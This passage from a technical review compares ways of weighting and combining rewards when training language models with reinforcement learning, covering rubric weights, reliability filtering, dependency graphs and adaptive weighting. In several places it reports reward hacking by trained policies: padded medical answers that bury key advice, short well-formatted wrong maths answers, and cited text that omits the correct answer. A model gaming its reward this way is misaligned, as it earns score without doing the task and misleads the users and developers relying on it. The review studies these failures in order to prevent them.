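ArmoRM and ENCORE base their claims on accuracy, the share of stored pairs in which the reward model ranks the preferred response first. High accuracy shows that the weighted total usually ranks responses correctly when they are like those in the test. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which affects the advantages in training. It also counts all mistakes equally, whereas training pushes the policy toward the mistakes that raise its reward. A reward that ranks 95% of stored pairs correctly can still train a policy to pad its answers if it overrates padding in the other 5%.

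*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that, during training, a reward model scores only the policy's own responses to the training prompts. If those responses differ greatly from the stored pairs, accuracy measured on the pairs may be misleading. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues used a synthetic setting and found only a weak positive relation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

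*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how a reward model's benchmark score relates to its performance in two uses. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. In one of these uses, each of 113 reward models chose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The accuracy of these choices had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

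Malik and colleagues then used PPO to train a policy with each of 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies of about the same quality. When the reward model and the policy came from different model families or versions, the policy was much worse, even if the reward model had scored near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for training but not sufficient.

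Better weights may therefore raise accuracy by a few points without affecting the policy. Li and colleagues tested ENCORE's weights only on stored pairs, so its effect on training is unknown.

### Importance labels in rubrics

Developers who have no preference data can write the weights down. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. The model labelled each criterion by importance, and the researchers assigned a number to each label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall. They worded the pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the weight by avoiding the error. In the explicit version of the reward, a judge checks each criterion separately:

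R = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the response satisfies criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. With these weights, an essential criterion isn't strictly required. Missing one lowers the score exactly as much as missing one important and one optional criterion (0.7 + 0.3), so a response can make up for a wrong diagnosis by satisfying two lesser criteria.

In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10. This avoids the need to choose numerical weights, but it doesn't show how the judge balanced the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both versions, and the implicit one gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it outperformed a judge that rated answers without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. The researchers describe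 fixed weighted sums as easier to control but potentially brittle.

The importance labels had little effect. In an ablation on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the model scored 37.2% when trained with full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. The difference from removing the labels is small enough to be chance, but the lower score with only the essential criteria suggests that the additional criteria were useful. Loye and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit over fixed weights when they let a judge write weights for each task in safe tool use.

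### Criteria with unstable verdicts

A judge model can grade the same response differently a second time. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three judge models grade 100 fixed responses four times each. Even GPT-6 Astra, the most stable of the three, changed its total score for 24% of the responses. This noise can make equally good responses appear to differ in quality, so that training rewards some more than others by chance. For example, if a judge passes every response on some criterion with a probability of one half, the average of five verdicts varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.22.

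RAR² estimates how much of the variation is real. The policy samples 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge grades each response five times on every criterion. The reliability of an average of K verdicts is

ρ_K = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

where φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. Reliability is the share of the variance in the averaged verdicts that comes from stable differences between responses. With five verdicts, it reaches one half when φ is 1/6. RAR² computes the probability that reliability is at least one half and drops the criterion for that prompt if this probability is below 0.55. The remaining criteria keep their original weights, so the method in effect multiplies each weight by 0 or 1.

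Over three runs, the average score on five medical and professional test sets rose from 30.6 to 33.7 for a 4B model and from 43.9 to 47.5 for a 30B model. The baseline also averaged five verdicts for each criterion, so the extra grading doesn't explain the gain. Removing the same share of criteria at random made the 4B model worse than the baseline on every test set. In blind comparisons of the 4B models, experts preferred the RAR² model's answer on 72 of 100 medical questions and the baseline's on 9. On 100 legal and financial questions, they preferred the RAR² model's answer on 79 and the baseline's on 18.

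The method is sensitive to its threshold. At 0.40 it removed less than 2% of the criteria and gained at most 0.6 points. At 0.70 it removed 26% on HealthBench and about 12% elsewhere, and the results fell below the baseline on all five test sets.

The paper reports that on the legal and financial questions, the share of the training judge's verdicts that contradicted the experts fell from 27.8% to 1.8%. Dropping criteria can't explain the whole decrease, so something else must have differed between the two measurements. RAR² dropped only 15% of the verdicts and should have left the others unchanged, so at least 11% should still have been wrong.

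A stable judge can also be inaccurate, because a judge that always makes the same mistake passes the reliability test. When Yin and colleagues made the judge always give its most probable verdict, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with the experts fell by more than 15%.

### Criteria that depend on other criteria

A correct verdict can still deserve no credit. A response may cite evidence for a claim that is false, or lack a medical disclaimer when it gave no medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, argue that a weighted sum mishandles such cases because it treats the criteria as independent. Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of dependencies for each rubric before training. If p_i is the judge's score for criterion i, GEAR replaces it with

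q_i = p_i × Π_j [q_j + (1 − q_j)λ_ij]

where j runs over the criteria on which i depends. The factor λ is the share of credit that survives when the condition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with q_i in place of p_i.

Suppose a response scores 0.9 on use of evidence, and factual accuracy is a strong prerequisite for that criterion. The evidence score falls only to 0.83 if the response scores 0.9 on factual accuracy, but to 0.25 if it scores 0.1. The weight on evidence is the same in both cases, but the evidence score contributes less when factual accuracy is low. Fixed weights alone cannot produce this effect.

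Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a plain weighted sum and with a hard gate, which removes all credit when a condition fails. The table shows average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks over three training runs.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discards valid credit when the judge is uncertain. If the cut-off is 0.5 and a strong prerequisite scores 0.45, a hard gate removes all the credit, whereas GEAR keeps 56% of it. A graph with randomly rewired dependencies gave no improvement over the weighted sum, so the specific dependencies matter. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the cases that weren't ties.

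Rewording the criteria achieves part of GEAR's gain. When Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the text of the dependent criterion and kept the plain weighted sum, the average over both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Another part of the gain may come from GEAR lowering the influence of dependent criteria in general, even when their conditions are met. Where the judge found both a dependent criterion and its condition satisfied, GEAR kept on average only 27% of that criterion's credit, although it kept 65% in a smaller set of cases labelled by people. Testing a weighted sum with permanently lower weights on dependent criteria would show how much this contributes.

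### Reweighting and reward hacking

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether better weights prevent reward hacking. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, each with a long checklist, and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The table shows averages over three seeds for the trained models.

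| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| One holistic score for the same checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

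Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote answers four times as long and often buried the important advice in them. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

This strategy raised the reward from the start. In the untrained model's answers, naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

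The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the total. They also set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero and penalised needless medical tests. Appropriateness didn't improve, perhaps because the critical criteria still weighed too little. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended up with roughly 38% of the positive weight, so a response could miss every one of them and still earn about 62% of the points. They would have needed about five times their original weight to outweigh the rest. The experiment doesn't settle whether a more extreme reweighting would work.

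Grouping criteria so that the reward requires all of them changes the incentives in a way that modest reweighting can't. Suppose a model satisfies three equally weighted criteria with independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the reward is a sum, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds the same amount to the expected reward. If the reward requires all three, raising the lowest probability by 0.1 adds 4.5 times as much as raising one of the others (0.9 × 0.9 against 0.9 × 0.2), so the model gains most by improving on the criterion it usually fails.

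Although this result seems to conflict with the failure of the hard gate in Lv and colleagues' experiments, strictness doesn't explain the improvement here either. Partial credit within each ProRubric group gave almost the same appropriateness (36.3) as all-or-nothing credit. In the successful rewards from both papers, a criterion's contribution depends on the rest of the answer.

None of the alternatives brought appropriateness back to its original 54.1. Points from different groups still add up, so a model can still gain by writing more. The results vary by subject. In science, the holistic score and grouping the unchanged criteria each recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, against 7.5 for ProRubric. In writing, training on the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. The scores come from a judge model that agreed with physicians slightly less than the physicians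 agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65).

### Importance, reliability and value judgements

Supporters of unequal weights can point out that choosing equal weights also sets priorities. A medical rubric with equal weights penalizes a missed emergency referral no more than a missing reminder to drink water. Gunjal and colleagues hold that factual correctness has to outweigh style, and few developers would disagree. Discounting noisy scores also has experimental support. RAR² improved trained policies by removing unreliable criteria, and learned weights beat equal ones in most of Fan and colleagues' tests of rubric rankings.

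Learned weights can overfit. ArmoRM's gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and produces only 19 numbers, so it has ample capacity to learn quirks of its preference data. Li and colleagues add that learned weights often transfer poorly and need recalibrating for each new dataset, although they don't test this directly. They also warn that tuning weights on a benchmark leaks test data into the method. Learned weights also depend on the mix of prompts. If most preference pairs concern harmless requests, the two responses in a pair rarely differ in safety, so the data contain little information about how much safety should count when it conflicts with helpfulness.

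A fitted weight is also partly a value judgement, though it can look like a measurement. It reflects the trade-offs that a particular group of raters accepted on a particular set of prompts, so a developer who uses it adopts those raters' priorities. A formula based on reliability can also build in a value judgement, but less visibly. For example, ENCORE lowers the weight on a privacy rule if the ratings for it are scattered, however serious a breach of privacy would be.

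RAR² never drops a criterion whose weight is 8 or more, so a noisy judge can't remove what the rubric's writers considered most important. Developers can reduce the noise in such a criterion by averaging several verdicts, without changing its weight. If two verdicts on the same response have a correlation of 0.3, averaging five of them raises the reliability from 0.30 to 0.68.

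## Weights that change during training

Developers usually set learned weights and rubric weights before training starts, while adaptive weights change with the policy during training. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) documents the kind of failure that adaptive weights are meant to prevent.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, using three equally weighted rewards: one for a correct answer, one for the required format and one for limited length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together gained 0.696 points, about four times the 0.168 that accuracy lost. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two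 of the three points.

### Why the shortcut paid

Yuan and colleagues describe a trap in which the easy rewards improve first, short wrong answers fill most of the groups, and correct answers become so rare that GRPO has few left to reinforce. They blame the way the rewards are added together, because this can happen even when no individual reward is faulty.

The length limit also creates a simpler incentive to answer briefly. The length reward is 1 up to 2,800 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops. A response that hits the limit normally has no final answer and no closing tag, so its total reward is 0. Suppose long reasoning on a hard problem finishes within the limit 60% of the time, and 80% of those finished responses are correct. Its average total reward is 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, less than the 2 points for a short wrong answer. Equal weights therefore favour short answers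 on such a problem, even if the model samples plenty of correct ones.

### How AMRP sets its weights

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP). It keeps a running average μ_i and standard deviation σ_i for each reward and computes three factors from them:

S_i = softplus(k_s (μ̄ − μ_i))

V_i = 1 + λσ_i / (μ_i + ε)

P_i = softplus(−k_p Δ_i)

Here μ̄ is the mean of the running averages, Δ_i is the latest change in μ_i, and ε is a small constant. The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) is always positive and rises smoothly with z. S_i measures shortfall and is large when a reward lags behind the others. V_i measures volatility and is large when a reward varies a lot relative to its average. P_i measures lack of progress and is large when a reward is falling. AMRP multiplies the factors and rescales the results so that the K weights average 1:

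w_i = K S_i V_i P_i / Σ_j S_j V_j P_j

The resulting weights can be very unequal. Suppose that all three rewards are 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.2, format and length average 0.95, and none of these averages is changing. With the settings that Yuan and colleagues used for mathematics (k_s = k_p = 5 and λ = 1), accuracy gets a weight of 2.78 and the other two get 0.11 each. This ratio of about 25 to 1 means that the model trains on little besides accuracy.

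### AMRP's results in mathematics

The table shows averages over three mathematics tests, in per cent. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method with two versions, one that favours rewards with low averages and one that favours rewards that are improving.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
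| GRPO, fixed 2:1:1 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| GRPO, DRBO favouring low rewards | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| GRPO, DRBO favouring improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| GRPO, AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 |

AMRP has the highest accuracy and is the only method in the table that improved on the untrained model. However, the equal-weight model has a higher equal average, at 75.4 compared with 66.8 for AMRP. Most developers of a mathematics model would choose AMRP's result because they value accuracy more than format and length, but they could have expressed that preference with fixed weights.

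The fixed 2:1:1 weights and both versions of DRBO give better evidence that equal weights failed here. All three ended with higher scores than equal weights on accuracy, format and length, so different priorities can't explain the gap. Equal-weight training missed a policy that scores higher even when the three rewards are weighted equally, as expected if training got trapped.

It is less clear whether the weights have to change during training. Yuan and colleagues tried only one set of unequal fixed weights, 2:1:1, whereas AMRP can reach ratios of 25:1. The change between steps 35 and 40 would have raised the total reward at any accuracy weight up to 4.1 times the others, so 2:1:1 was too weak to discourage it. Fixed weights of 5:1:1 or 10:1:1 would be a fairer test. Switching to GDPO with equal weights also recovered 15 points of accuracy, and switching to PPO recovered 17. Adding AMRP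 to GDPO and PPO raised accuracy by a further 4.7 and 3.5 points, respectively.

These smaller gains are close to what chance could produce. The main results come from single runs, but one comparison suggests how much runs vary. In the mathematics experiments, AMRP recomputes its weights after every step from the reward statistics alone, so the starting weights directly affect only the first step. Yet starting from 2:1:1 instead of equal weights lowered final accuracy from 60.7% to 57.4%. Removing any one of the three factors lowered it by a similar amount, to between 56.3% and 57.1%. Removing volatility also gave better accuracy than keeping it at half strength (56.3% against 54.5%). The experiments therefore don't show that all three factors are necessary.

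### Citations and correlated rewards

AMRP's results on questions that need cited answers don't depend on how the developer ranks the rewards. The two rewards measured correctness and citation quality. With Llama 3.1 8B, AMRP raised average correctness from 37.4 under equal weights to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. With Qwen3-4B, the gains were 5.3 and 10.9 points, respectively. Yuan and colleagues give an example of the shortcut that equal weights allow. The retrieved evidence named Rob Davies as the answer, but the model wrote a fluent, cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry without naming him. The test scores used the same kinds of automatic checks as the training rewards, so some of the improvement could come from learning to pass those checks.

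AMRP's gains over equal weights nearly disappeared when the rewards were strongly correlated. For general requests, Yuan and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. AMRP beat equal weights by 0.6 points with Qwen and 0.5 with Llama on a 100-point scale, which is consistent with the composite-correlation formula.

### A bonus for extending the Pareto front

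Lu and colleagues developed two methods that they call dynamic reward weighting. Their theoretical argument against fixed weights doesn't cover policies that sample their responses, so support for the methods has to come from experiments.

Their hypervolume-guided method needs weights from the developer. The hypervolume of a set of checkpoints is the size of the region of outcomes that they dominate. With two rewards, checkpoints at (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7) dominate an area of 0.47, measured from zero. A new checkpoint at (0.7, 0.6) increases the area to 0.51, so it contributes ΔHV = 0.04. After each step, the method evaluates the model on validation problems and multiplies the next step's rewards by

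0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

The factor is 0.5 if the model has not extended the front and 0.56 in the example. It multiplies the whole weighted sum, so the ratios between the weights stay the same. In REINFORCE, it acts much like a change in the learning rate. In standard GRPO, it should have almost no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless report differences under GRPO. They trained Qwen3-8B for accuracy, conciseness and clarity with three sets of weights. Adding the hypervolume-guided bonus to these weights changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.8 percentage points and average length by between −82 and +81 tokens. Unless their version of GRPO omits the division, these differences mostly reflect variation between repeated runs.

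### Weights based on gradients

The second method changes the ratios between the weights and needs no priorities from the developer. At each step it computes a separate gradient ∇J_i for each objective and compares it with the sum of all the gradients:

I_i = ∇J_i · Σ_k ∇J_k

w_i ← w_i exp(ηI_i / μ), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

In this formula, η is a learning rate, and a larger μ makes the weights change more slowly. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a direction that also helps the others. Suppose the gradients for accuracy, clarity and conciseness are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0.5). Their sum is (2, 1.5), so the three values of I are 4, 3.5 and −1.25. If η/μ is 0.1, one update moves the weights from one third each to 0.39, 0.37 and 0.23. In the real experiment, the weight for conciseness also fell quickly, to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight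 went to accuracy.

Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between two weights stays below a fixed bound if the step sizes η/μ have a finite sum. The bound is loose. With three objectives, gradients with norm at most 1, step sizes that sum to 1 and weights that start equal, the bound is e⁶, or about 400, but the ratio can't exceed about 9.5. The proof doesn't show that the weights move towards better values.

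The gradient-based method beat all three sets of fixed weights on every measure with REINFORCE. With GRPO, it tied the best of them on accuracy and beat them all on length and clarity. These experiments used a decaying learning rate, whereas the hypervolume experiments used a constant one, and some other settings also differed. The table compares fixed weights from both sets of experiments, on the same model and dataset. RLOO is a variant of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other responses as the baseline. Each cell gives accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the run's Pareto-optimal checkpoints.

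| Weights and learning rate | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, decaying | 0.836, 650, 0.980 | 0.802, 1,202, 0.868 | 0.820, 701, 0.980 |
| Equal, decaying | 0.830, 861, 0.960 | 0.760, 1,336, 0.850 | 0.820, 847, 0.937 |
| Equal, constant | 0.832, 687, 0.935 | 0.798, 872, 0.994 | 0.820, 720, 0.940 |
| 1:1.5:1.5, constant | 0.837, 650, 0.970 | 0.778, 676, 0.985 | 0.830, 565, 0.967 |

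With the constant learning rate, fixed weights do about as well as the gradient-based method. Under GRPO, weights of 1:1.5:1.5 give nearly the same result on all three measures. Under REINFORCE, equal weights give almost the same accuracy and much shorter, clearer answers. Much of the adaptive method's apparent advantage therefore comes from comparing it with fixed weights under settings that suited fixed weights poorly. In further tests, Lu and colleagues used one constant learning rate for every method and still reported better trade-offs for adaptive weights, including on a task that combines correct database queries with security.

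They also report that neither method helped much when the objectives truly conflicted, as with Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate. They suggest that these models lack the capacity to improve on both objectives or have already reached their limits, in which case changing the weights can only improve one objective by worsening the other.

### A trigger that costs almost nothing

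*SAW* found that computing a gradient for each of two rewards increased the time per training step by 159% to 189%. Its own method instead uses only each reward's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean), and adds less than 3%. The weight is proportional to this ratio, so a reward loses weight as its scores become high and uniform.

If a model earns a 0/1 reward with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) and its coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p). Weighting the reward by its coefficient of variation therefore makes its standard deviation proportional to the failure rate, 1 − p. In the earlier example, the model earned independent rewards for accuracy 10% of the time and for format 50% of the time. Equal weights gave accuracy an effective weight of 26%, and SAW's weights would raise it to 76%, ignoring differences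 between prompts.

In SAW's tool-calling experiment, the correctness reward levelled off before the format reward, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw the opposite order in mathematics. This difference is an argument for adaptive weights, because a developer may not know in advance which reward will take longer to level off.

SAW's measured gains over equal weights were small. It raised overall tool-calling accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across two model sizes and both GRPO and GDPO. For summaries, it raised a judge's score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. It also scored slightly higher overall than the gradient-based method in every comparison. The researchers repeated the evaluations four times but don't report repeating the training runs.

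The coefficient of variation also depends on where a reward's zero lies. A reward with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 has a coefficient of 1. Adding 1 to every score reduces the coefficient to 0.33 without changing how the responses rank. The *SAW* paper acknowledges this limitation. It matters most for reward models fitted to preferences, whose scores have no natural zero.

### Targets and failure rates

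Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, set a target for each reward instead. They trained a 14B model to compare two responses by simulating a discussion among several judges, with rewards for the outcome, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and the format. Their method, AdaReward, updates the weights every five steps. If a reward averages δ below its target, its proposed weight is w(1 + 0.5δ), where w is the old weight. If the reward is above its target, δ is negative and the proposed weight is w(1 + 0.1δ). The new weight is 30% of the old one plus 70% of the proposed one, with upper and lower limits.

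Suppose the outcome reward stays 0.2 below its target of 0.95. Its weight starts at 5, grows by 7% per update and comes close to its limit of 10 after about 50 steps. The format weight starts at 2 and hardly falls, because the format reward has a target of 0.99 and can't exceed 1, so the weight shrinks by at most 0.07% per update. In this case AdaReward mainly raises the ratio of the outcome weight to the format weight from 2.5 to about 5 early in training, and fixed weights could set that ratio from the start.

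AdaReward beat fixed weights with both algorithms. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.0% with GRPO and from 89.7% to 91.3% with GDPO. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors, the gains were 1.7 points with GRPO and 2.6 with GDPO. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already reached 89.5% on RewardBench, so GRPO with fixed weights lowered the model's accuracy on that benchmark. Qian and colleagues don't report results for other fixed weights or repeated runs.

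In rubric-based training, a single criterion may apply to only one prompt, which gives too little data to adjust its weight. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, therefore pool criteria of similar importance and type into groups. At the end of each training stage, they measure how often the policy fails each group's criteria and update the group's adjustment τ:

τ ← τ + η(group's failure rate − average failure rate)

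Each criterion's weight is its original weight multiplied by e^τ. For example, when η is 0.5 and a group fails 60% of the time, compared with an average of 40%, the weight rises by about 10%. Limits on τ preserve the developer's order of importance by keeping an optional criterion from outweighing a comparable essential one.

MetaRubric beat GRPO with a fixed rubric on all four medical benchmarks. On PubMedQA with Qwen3-4B, for example, it scored 78.4% against 72.4%. But besides changing the weights, MetaRubric rewrites criteria, checks that responses contain the evidence for each claim, and adds a separate question-answering reward. Freezing both the wording and the weights of the criteria lowered the score by 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and by 4.4 points on a set of questions about dental X-rays.

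To test whether the final rubric was enough by itself, Fan and Yoon also trained the model from the start on the rubric that MetaRubric had ended with. This recovered only 5% of the full method's gain on HealthBench-Hard and 21% on the dental questions. The scores, 9.0 and 21.8, were lower than those from ordinary GRPO with the original rubric (10.6 and 23.2). They attribute this to late-stage criteria being less useful at the beginning of training. The results are the most direct evidence among these methods that the sequence of changes matters, not just the final weights, though each result comes from one seed and the rubric's wording changed along with its weights.

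### Help the slow reward or the fast one?

Most of these methods give more weight to rewards on which the model is doing badly. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse. It trains models to play characters and scores them on dialogue, knowledge of the character and style. It predicts each reward's next value by fitting a straight line to that reward's recent averages, then gives the most weight to the reward that most exceeds its prediction. Liao and colleagues reason that this reward is currently the easiest to improve.

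Suppose accuracy has been stuck at 5% while format has just jumped from 50% to 60%. AMRP and SAW would put more weight on accuracy, and MOA would put more on format. Lu and colleagues' gradient-based method might also reduce the weight on accuracy, because rare successes tend to produce a small gradient. Extra weight on accuracy makes sense if the policy could learn to solve the problems but has mostly been learning format instead, whereas if the problems are too hard for the model, the extra weight mostly amplifies noise.

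Liao and colleagues state a theorem that their weights produce a larger immediate improvement than equal weights. According to their proof sketch, the advantage is proportional to the covariance between the amount by which a reward exceeds its trend and the squared length of its gradient. The result therefore holds only when this covariance is positive, which the method does not guarantee. In their experiment, GRPO scored 4.34 on a five-point role-playing benchmark. Adding explicit reasoning and examples from a stronger model raised the score to 4.70. Adding the adaptive weights as well, together with a filter for conflicting responses, raised it only to 4.75.

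Which of DRBO's two versions works better can depend on the task. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics tests with Qwen3-4B, favouring improving rewards gave an accuracy of 51.2%, against 43.5% for favouring low ones. On cited answers with the same model, favouring low rewards gave an overall score of 57.6, against 51.0 for equal weights and 44.8 for favouring improving rewards.

### A moving target

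Fixed weights define an objective, so a developer can say which policy would be best, whereas adaptive weights depend on the policy, so the objective shifts as the policy improves. The total reward also becomes hard to interpret. If the accuracy reward is 0.3 and the format reward is 1, their equal average is 0.65. Putting 90% of the weight on accuracy lowers the total to 0.37, although the model has not changed.

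Training may never settle if the weights keep changing. In the earlier example, the policy can give a helpful response scoring (1, 0) or a safe one scoring (0, 1). If the weights always favour the reward with the lower average, a policy that always gives the helpful response shifts the weight to safety. If the policy then switches entirely to the safe response, the weight shifts back and the cycle repeats. With small enough steps, training may instead settle near an even mix of the two responses, which no fixed weights can make the unique best policy. Adaptive weights can therefore reach a useful compromise, but the rule that does so here resembles maximising the lower average reward.

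Such a rule also favors some rewards over others. AMRP's shortfall factor compares the rewards' averages directly, as if all of them should reach the same level. If the model can reach only 0.6 on accuracy but 1.0 on format, accuracy keeps most of the weight until training ends. This suits mathematics, but it would be less suitable if the low reward measured something minor, such as an optional matter of style. AMRP and SAW both let the developer multiply the adaptive weights by fixed priorities, but the developer then has to choose those priorities, which adaptive weighting seemed to make unnecessary.

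The methods also add settings to tune. Three fixed weights have only two ratios to tune. AMRP has a strength for each of its three factors, a smoothing rate and an update interval, and Yuan and colleagues used different values for different tasks. AdaReward has four targets, four starting weights, limits, step sizes and a smoothing rate. SAW has almost no settings to tune. In mathematics with GRPO, Yuan and colleagues tried twelve AMRP configurations but only two sets of fixed weights. All twelve configurations, with accuracies from 54.5% to 60.7%, beat both sets, but the published default was the best of the twelve. A fair comparison would also try twelve sets of fixed weights.

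### The precedent in multi-task learning

A similar debate took place in research on multi-task learning, where a single network learns several tasks. Each task has its own loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce. The simplest method minimises the plain sum of the losses. Researchers worried that tasks would interfere with one another and designed optimisers to prevent it. One of them, PCGrad, removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another's. If two gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), their sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress in the first direction. PCGrad changes the gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), whose sum is (0.5, 1.5).

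Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested several such optimisers against the plain sum in image classification and reinforcement learning. They gave every method the same standard safeguards against overfitting and instability. None of the optimisers consistently beat the plain sum, although most of them need a separate gradient for each task. On a two-task set of handwritten digits, the confidence intervals from ten runs overlapped. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the optimisers had looked better in earlier work partly because they reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do. Several earlier papers had also reported results on validation data, which makes it easier to overfit to the measure of success.

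In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) similarly found, from large experiments on language and vision, that the special methods gave no improvement beyond what traditional optimisation could achieve. Kurin and colleagues defend a baseline of equal weights with good regularisation, but they summarise Xin and colleagues as arguing that tuned weights can match the special methods. Neither result implies that untuned equal weights are always good enough.

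Two later tests on language models give the special optimisers little support. Lu and colleagues tried PAMA, which adapts an older multi-task method that looks for a direction in which every objective improves. Accuracy with PAMA was between 0.34 and 0.38, while every set of fixed weights scored above 0.75. They had to reimplement PAMA because its code was not public, so an error in their version could explain some of the gap. The SAW paper tested the gradient-based method of Lu and colleagues on tool calling, where overall accuracy differed from that of equal weights by −0.7 to +0.9 points.

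The precedent applies only partly to reinforcement learning, because supervised tasks keep their training data whatever the weights are. If one task gets too little weight for a while, the network still has correct answers to learn from and can recover. A language model in reinforcement learning learns from its own responses, and once it stops producing correct ones, raising the weight on accuracy may no longer help. Kurin and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tests cover part of this difference, but their rewards came from separate tasks. Yuan and colleagues' rewards all scored the same response, so a short wrong answer could earn two of them while displacing the correct answers that would have earned the third.

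## How published training recipes combine rewards

Most of the comparisons so far involved small models and short training runs. Companies that release large models also have to decide how to combine rewards, and some describe their methods in technical reports. The most detailed reports come from developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some of these developers add the rewards with equal or chosen weights. Others switch between rewards at a threshold or train on different rewards at different times.

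### A threshold in Llama 2

Meta avoided weights altogether in *Llama 2* (2023). It had one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, both with scores from 0 to 1, and it tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. If R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score, the combined score was

R_c = R_s if the prompt is tagged or R_s < 0.15, and R_h otherwise

If a response to an untagged prompt scores 0.10 on safety and 0.95 on helpfulness, an equal average would give it a reward of 0.53, but Meta's rule gives it 0.10. If the safety score rises to 0.20, the reward under Meta's rule becomes 0.95, and raising the safety score further doesn't increase it.

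Meta justified the threshold by its accuracy as a filter, not by comparing it with other ways of combining the scores. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. On untagged prompts, the rule would score the unsafe responses that the threshold missed on helpfulness alone.

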